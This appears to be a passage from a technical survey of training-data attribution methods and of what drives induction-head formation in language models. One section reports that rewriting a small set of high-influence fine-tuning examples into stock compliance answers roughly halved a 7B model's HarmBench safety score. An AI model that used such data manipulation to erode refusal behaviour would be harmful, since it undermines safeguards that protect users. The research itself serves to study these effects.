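Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, reduced the computation unrolling requires enough to apply it to a language model with 410 million weights. For each training sample and the step that used it, they calculate everything in the unrolling formula except the gradient of the test loss, which gives a list of numbers called a data value embedding. Multiplying this embedding by the gradient of the loss on any test sample gives the training sample's influence on that test sample.

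The calculation runs backwards from the last step:

1. At the last step, a sample's embedding is its gradient times the learning rate, because no training follows.
2. At the step before, it is the same product minus a correction for every sample in the last step. The correction is larger if the two samples' gradients are more alike.
3. Each earlier step adds corrections for all the samples after it.

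A text about quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow, since the model could have learned the same things from them. The corrections also rely on a Gauss-Newton approximation, so this method has the same difficulty with negative curvature. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the method's estimates correlated strongly with the effect of removing an image, either from the last epoch only or from all epochs. Influence functions correlated very weakly with both. Influence functions also give identical copies the same score, regardless of when they appear in the run.

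Wang, Song and colleagues then trained Pythia-410M on 1% of The Pile and calculated each batch's influence on the final model's validation loss. Influence was exceptionally high briefly at the start, stayed low for much longer, and then rose gradually until the end. They explain the early peak by the size of the gradients, which are large at first and then shrink so fast that later samples can't undo the first updates. Later batches with similar data reduce the influence of those from the middle of the run, but few batches follow the last ones. The late rise therefore doesn't mean that the model learned more from the last batches when it saw them.

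The chart shows each batch's influence divided by the learning rate at that step. If the learning rate starts low, as is common, the first batches had less effect than their peak in the chart suggests.

A separate experiment gives the pattern some practical support. Wang, Song and colleagues trained the same model with a procedure that picks training samples whose gradients resemble those of validation text. Using it only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as using it throughout. Using it only in the initial period of high influence, less than 4% of training, gave about half of the improvement. This shows that the choice of data matters at the start, but the researchers measured overall loss and did not look for any transition.

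The order of training can also change which text seems most important. In one experiment, a GPT-2 model was trained for three epochs on Wikipedia articles, and the test passage was a copy of a training passage about a military video game. After the first epoch, the most influential training passage was one about the history of a war. After the second and third epochs, it was the passage the test had been copied from.

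### Progress towards the final weights

Wang, Song and colleagues had to choose a test loss, and another choice might give a different result. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measure instead how much closer each update brings the weights to those at the end of the run. If an update moves the weights $w_t$ by $\Delta_t$, its contribution is the fall in squared distance to the final weights $w_T$:

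$$\lVert w_T-w_t\rVert^2-\lVert w_T-w_{t+1}\rVert^2=2\,\Delta_t\cdot(w_T-w_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2.$$

In the one-weight example, the weight goes from 0 to 2 to 3, so its squared distance from the final weight goes from 9 to 1 to 0. The first copy contributes 8 and the second contributes 1. An update that moves away from the final weights, or far enough past them, makes a negative contribution. A batch's contribution can then be divided among its samples.

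Nishida and colleagues applied this to 18 training runs with 154 checkpoints each. Six of the runs trained Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The other twelve came from PolyPythias, a set of further Pythia runs with different starting weights, data orders or both. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, which they describe in most detail, the average contribution peaked near step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1% of samples had a negative contribution. This share reached about 6% near step 90,000 and 8–10% near the end.

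The contribution of different kinds of text also changed during training. Early on, science and computing texts were common among the samples that contributed least. Later they made up less of that group and more of the top contributors, while books and literature became more common among the lowest contributors. This shift from literature to science appeared in most of the runs, although its timing varied with model size. Texts that a large Pythia model predicted poorly contributed most in the middle of training, whereas a curriculum from easy to hard would suggest that their contribution should keep growing towards the end.

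This seems to contradict Wang, Song and colleagues, who found the least influence in the middle of their run. But they trained on 1% of The Pile, about 3 billion tokens, which a full Pythia run covers in roughly 1,400 steps, so their whole run corresponds to the very beginning of this one. The measures also differ, since theirs estimates how much of an update's effect remains in the final model's loss, while this one tracks immediate progress through the space of weights.

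Part of the late decline follows from the definition. All the contributions in a run add up to the squared distance between the first and last weights, so the remaining contributions must add up to little once the weights are close to their final values. The rise in negative contributions may have a similar cause, because the direction to the final weights near the end of the run depends on the random details of the few remaining batches.

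Distance to the final weights can also be misleading when the path is curved. Suppose two weights start at (0, 0) and end at (2, 0), but have to go through (0, 2) to avoid a region of high loss. The squared distance goes from 4 to 8 to 0, so the updates that move the weights to (0, 2) get a negative score even though the model could not have reached its final weights without them.

For induction heads, the most serious problem is the spacing of the checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues treated every sample between two checkpoints as if the model had seen it at the earlier one. They tested this approximation on the smallest model by rerunning three intervals of 1,000 steps and saving every step. The approximate and exact contributions correlated at 0.95 after step 100,000 and 0.81 after step 10,000, but only 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which is about when induction heads form in many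 Pythia models.

The scores also depend on the endpoint. Using step 140,000 as the endpoint hardly changed the ranking of samples, but much earlier endpoints produced very different rankings. Someone studying a transition could therefore use a checkpoint just after it as the endpoint. The scores would still not establish that the samples caused the transition, since Nishida and colleagues did not retrain any models on altered data.

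### Grouping samples whose losses change together

These methods identify the samples that influenced the model, whereas Kangaslahti and colleagues identify the samples affected by the model's changes and use them to find transitions nobody has described. Their method, POLCA, divides each change in a sample's loss among directions in weight space, since a sample may depend on several abilities that develop at different times.

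1. At regular checkpoints, find the directions in which the total loss curves most steeply, leaving out those already found. Discard directions along which the average loss rises over the run.
2. For each sample and direction $b$, estimate the change in loss due to movement in that direction. To first order, it is $(b\cdot\nabla\ell)(b\cdot\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the movement between two checkpoints. The method adds a correction for curvature.
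3. Add up these changes over time, which gives one curve for each sample and direction.
4. In each direction separately, group the samples whose curves have similar shapes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by the ordinary loss separated the digits of the answer, but digits that required a carry made up at most 51% of any group. With POLCA, they made up as much as 97% of a group. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the groups included the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some pairs of groups, such as two kinds of noun phrase with similar grammar, moved in opposite directions.

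A group shows which samples benefited from a change, but not which ones produced it, because $\Delta$ combines the movement from all the training data. Replacing $\Delta$ with the movement due to a single training sample, and summing over a complete set of directions, would give the gradient product in TracIn. The two methods could therefore be combined to find a group that improves suddenly and then identify which updates improved it. This would need frequent checkpoints, which Kangaslahti and colleagues name as an obstacle for large models.

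### Contributions that cancel

Adding up contributions over a whole run can hide the changes that matter for studying transitions. In this example, a positive number means that training on a sample lowered the loss on a test sample.

| | First stage | Second stage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Sample B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Samples A and B both get a score of zero, although A mattered in both stages and B in neither. In the linear network, the influence of "dog" on "sparrow" is, like A's, first helpful and then harmful, though the two effects may not cancel exactly.

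The sum still shows whether the sample's contributions, taken together, left the final model better or worse, which may be all a developer needs to decide whether to keep sample A. Adding up absolute values instead would give A a score of 6, but would also count random fluctuations as influence, and the scores would no longer add up to the total change in loss.

The individual terms in the sum can also be kept. TracIn has a separate term for each checkpoint, SOURCE for each segment, and data value embedding for each step. Bae and colleagues used such terms in experiments where a network trained first on images of digits rotated by four different angles, then on images rotated by a fifth. They estimated how the images from the first stage alone affected the final model, which influence functions can't do because they have no way to separate the stages.

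However, the boundaries have to be in the right places. If the first segment in the example also included two thirds of the harmful period, the contributions would be +1 and −1, and most of the effect would disappear again.

The timing of the measurement also matters. TracIn records the immediate change in loss, while unrolling estimates the effect that remains at the end of training. If later training preserved a third of the benefit from the first stage but all of the harm from the second, sample A's contributions to the final model would be +1 and −3. Its net effect would be −2, even though its TracIn score is zero.

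An intermediate checkpoint is often a better endpoint than the final model for studying a transition. Wang, Song and colleagues can also calculate a sample's influence on such a checkpoint, so one could choose one just after the induction heads form and replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the induction score. This would estimate whether training on a particular text at a given step strengthened or weakened the heads. Wang, Song and colleagues applied the method only to losses, so its accuracy for a structure that is still forming is unknown.

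## Particular samples or general kinds of data

Attribution methods give every sample its own score, even if a sample affects the model only through a property it shares with thousands of others. Researchers can instead fix a statistic of the data, vary the individual texts, and check whether the statistic alone predicts what the model learns.

### How often token pairs repeat, and how reliably

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did this for induction heads. They trained transformers, most of them with two layers and 50 million weights, on a billion tokens of English web text. They took the first bend in the curve of the induction score as the point where the heads emerge. The number of training steps before this point fits the formula

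$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. No heads formed when the sequences had 16 tokens or fewer.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. But even a formula that predicted that the heads form at the same step in every run would produce a high correlation, because the number of tokens is the number of steps times $B$ times $C$, and the batches differed in size by several orders of magnitude. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about 820 million tokens, while Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion.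 Part of this gap may come from how formation is defined, since a head's score begins to rise before the head has fully formed.

The formula is still evidence against a single decisive document. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, it predicts that the heads form after about 19 million tokens for batches of 4 and about 410 million for batches of 512. If one document set off the change, the heads should form soon after the model trains on it, whatever the batch size.

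To see which property of the text matters, Aoyama and colleagues defined two statistics.

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same text, followed by some other token. At these positions, an induction head has something to look up.
- **Reliability** is how often the same token follows again.

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the second "cat" adds to the frequency, but it raises the reliability only if "sat" comes next.

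Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens from the pair statistics of web text, while forcing both quantities to chosen values in the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of values, and fitted the highest induction score in each model with

$$\text{score}\approx\sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472\ln f+1.251\ln r+2.322)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the frequency, $r$ is the reliability, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.019. The predicted score reaches one half when $r=0.156\,f^{-0.378}$, so rarer repetition has to be more reliable to reach that score.

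| Frequency | Reliability needed for a predicted score of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, called this boundary a "precise Pareto frontier". The current version calls it an "effective decision boundary", which better describes a smooth curve fitted to 60 models.

The number of repeated pairs is not enough to predict the result. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, 5% of all tokens complete a repeated pair, and the predicted score is 0.83. With a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, the share is still 5%, but the predicted score is 0.02. This may help to explain why reweighting worked in the earlier experiments. Multiplying the loss on repeated pairs by four trains the model as if repetition were more reliable than it is. If the same token follows again one time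 in five, a weight of four raises its share of the total weight at those positions from one fifth to one half.

In a further experiment, Aoyama and colleagues used artificial languages with 10,000 tokens. Induction heads formed whenever repetition was frequent and reliable and each token affected which one came next. Near the threshold for frequency and reliability, other properties also mattered. At a repetition frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only when the language had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as natural languages do, and its tokens fell into categories.

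These data contain no natural text, so induction heads do not need any particular document to form. In an ordinary training set, a small share of documents could still supply most of the reliable repetition, and removing those documents might delay the heads' formation a lot.

### Diversity is a property of the whole data set

Some statistics do not belong to any one sample. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied sequences in which a trigger token appears twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed the first trigger (the answer). In the training data, the same number $\ell$ of random tokens comes before the first trigger and between the answer and the second trigger. If $\ell$ is 3, the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9.

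A model can solve this task by searching for the earlier trigger, as an induction head does, or by learning that position 9 always points to position 5. Both methods give the right answer on every training sequence, but only the search also works when the two stretches of random tokens differ in length.

Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on what they call the max-sum ratio,

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

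where $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with length $\ell$. If every sequence has $\ell=3$, the ratio is 1. If the lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, it is 0.27. Below a certain threshold the model learns the search, and above a similar one it relies on position and fails on some new sequences. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to one over the number of different trigger tokens.

This is because each length needs its own positional rule, so a mixture of lengths divides the training signal among many rules. The search is the same for every length, so all the sequences strengthen it. Having more trigger tokens makes the search harder to learn because it divides the search's training signal.

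The proof covers a one-layer model that receives the preceding token as part of its input and is trained with a single large step on each of its two weight matrices. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the ordinary way. More varied lengths again improved results on new sequences, but the change from one method to the other was less sharp.

Whether a sequence with $\ell=8$ adds diversity depends on the other sequences. It works against the shortcut if most of them have different lengths, but strengthens the shortcut if they all have length 8 too. An influence score can reflect this because it depends on the rest of the data, but the same sequence could have the opposite score in another data set.

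### Removing the top images for a concept

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to remove the samples that shape an internal structure. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They looked for two concepts in its layers: snakes, and places where fine detail borders on a smooth area. For each concept, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from a layer's activity. They then used TRAK, an approximate attribution method, to rank the training images by their importance to the probe's predictions.

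Konz and colleagues removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, trained new networks and fitted new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept. The researchers conclude that a concept depends diffusely on many examples, and note that most examples had similar attribution scores.

The test is less severe than it appears from the figure of 10,000. The training set had only about 2,200 snake pictures, and the new probes still learned from all of them, including any that the network was no longer trained on. A probe may recognise snakes from general features such as scales and curves, even in a network trained on few snakes. The paper's abstract says the concept stayed in the same location, but the retraining experiment measured only one layer. For the other concept, the probe's test set had only 20 images.

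### Deleting, doubling and rewriting influential examples

A more recent study, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared several ways of changing the same influential samples. It studied fine-tuning, where developers train an existing language model further on instructions with suitable answers. It focused on abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The study used the same procedure for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

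1. Fine-tune the model on 64,000 instructions with answers, and use EK-FAC to estimate how each example affects the probability of abstaining on 300 separate questions.
2. Select the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. Each set makes up 2.5% of the data.
3. Delete one set, double its weight, or keep its instructions and replace the answers. The new answers are either stock refusals or stock promises to comply.
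4. Fine-tune the original model again on the changed data, in the same order, and compare the result with the same change to random examples.

Deleting or doubling the selected data had weak, unstable effects. They were not reliably larger than the effects of random selection and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the data worked much better. The next table shows how often the models abstained on unanswerable questions after stock refusals replaced the answers.

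| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Highest scores rewritten | Lowest scores rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast when they studied refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the unchanged model had a safety score of 0.841. Deleting the examples with the highest influence scores lowered it to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Replacing the answers in the highest-scoring examples with promises to comply lowered it to 0.416, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631. But on another benchmark, made up of prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules, rewriting random examples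 reduced safety slightly more than rewriting the highest-scoring ones.

Luo and colleagues point out that an influence function measures the effect of changing how much an example counts, whereas rewriting the example changes what it teaches. The stock refusals also resemble the abstaining answers they used to calculate the scores. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can use influence scores to find good places to insert a new lesson, but not that the original examples caused the original behaviour.

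Influence seems to have picked out a kind of example here. Examples at both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions. The ranking from the smallest model also usually selected better examples than chance for the three other models, which would be surprising if the scores depended on peculiarities of one training run. Luo and colleagues also tried choosing examples by how strongly the model's internal activity marked them as unanswerable. This worked about as well as influence for discouraging abstention but added little when the aim was to encourage it, probably because many of these examples already had abstaining answers.

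Better attribution may not make deletion work. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Dohun Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) removed the fine-tuning documents most closely connected with various broad behaviours. They identified these documents with several methods, including having a language model read every document. Removing them often worked less well than removing documents at random.

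These fine-tuning results show that a high rank alone does not predict the effect of deletion. None of them concerns a transition such as the formation of induction heads, which happens early in pretraining.

### Why a high score can go with a weak effect

Redundancy can explain part of this. Suppose that 1,000 samples teach the same pattern, and that a single weight $w$ measures how well the model has learned it. Each of these samples has a loss of $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$, while the rest of the data pulls the weight towards zero with a total loss of $50w^2$. If $S$ is the total importance of the 1,000 samples, training settles at

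$$w=\frac{S}{S+100},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{dw}{dS}=\frac{100}{(S+100)^2}.$$

With $S=1{,}000$, the weight $w$ is 0.909 and each sample's influence on it is about 0.00008. These 1,000 samples still rank highest because no other sample raises $w$, so a high rank doesn't mean that a sample has a large influence.

| Change to the data | Weight $w$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | |
| Delete 1 sample | 0.909 | −0.00008 |
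| Delete 500 samples | 0.833 | −0.076 |
| Double the importance of 500 samples | 0.938 | +0.028 |
| Rewrite 500 samples to teach $w=0$ | 0.455 | −0.455 |
| Delete all 1,000 samples | 0 | −0.909 |

The model depends completely on having samples of this kind, but hardly at all on any individual sample. Deleting half of them has little effect because the model can still learn the pattern from the other half. Rewriting half has six times the effect because the rewritten samples counteract the rest.

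The individual scores also add up to only 0.083, while deleting all 1,000 samples lowers the weight by 0.909. Each score assumes that the other 999 samples are still there. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing samples. A small predicted effect is therefore weak evidence that removing a whole group would barely change the model.

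Redundancy also makes attribution harder. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varied the redundancy of a training corpus while keeping the training procedure fixed, and found that attribution methods performed worse when redundancy was higher.

But redundancy cannot explain all of Luo and colleagues' results. In the example, deleting samples always moves the weight in the expected direction, and deleting more always moves it further. Luo and colleagues repeated their experiment with 800 and 3,200 examples and found no such pattern for deletion or doubling, so some of the scores may have been wrong. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for poor scores: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and changes in weights that do not translate into changes in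 behaviour. It is also possible that the pretrained model already had the behaviour and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring it out.

### Separating a text from its kind

Deleting influential texts and comparing the result with random deletion can't separate a text's own effect from that of its kind, because random texts differ from influential ones in both respects. For induction heads, a better experiment would compare three changes to the same training run:

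1. Remove the texts with the highest influence on the induction score.
2. Remove the same number of texts with low scores, matched to the influential ones for frequency and reliability of repetition, length, source and place in the run.
3. Replace each influential text with a disguised copy, in which every name and rare term becomes a different one throughout. The copy repeats itself in the same places but has different content.

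If removing the influential texts delays the heads, the two other changes would show why.

| Matched texts removed | Disguised copies used | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same delay | No delay | Only the measured properties of the texts matter |
| Little or no delay | No delay | The texts share a pattern of repetition that the matching missed |
| Little or no delay | Same delay | The content of these particular texts matters |

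The experiment would need several seeds for each version, plus ordinary runs and runs with random deletions for comparison. Aoyama and colleagues' models would be small enough for this. The experiment should also vary the number of texts removed, up to nearly all those with reliable repetition. If only the kind of data matters, removing a few texts should change little, and the delay should grow steeply as the data approach the boundary below which induction heads do not form.
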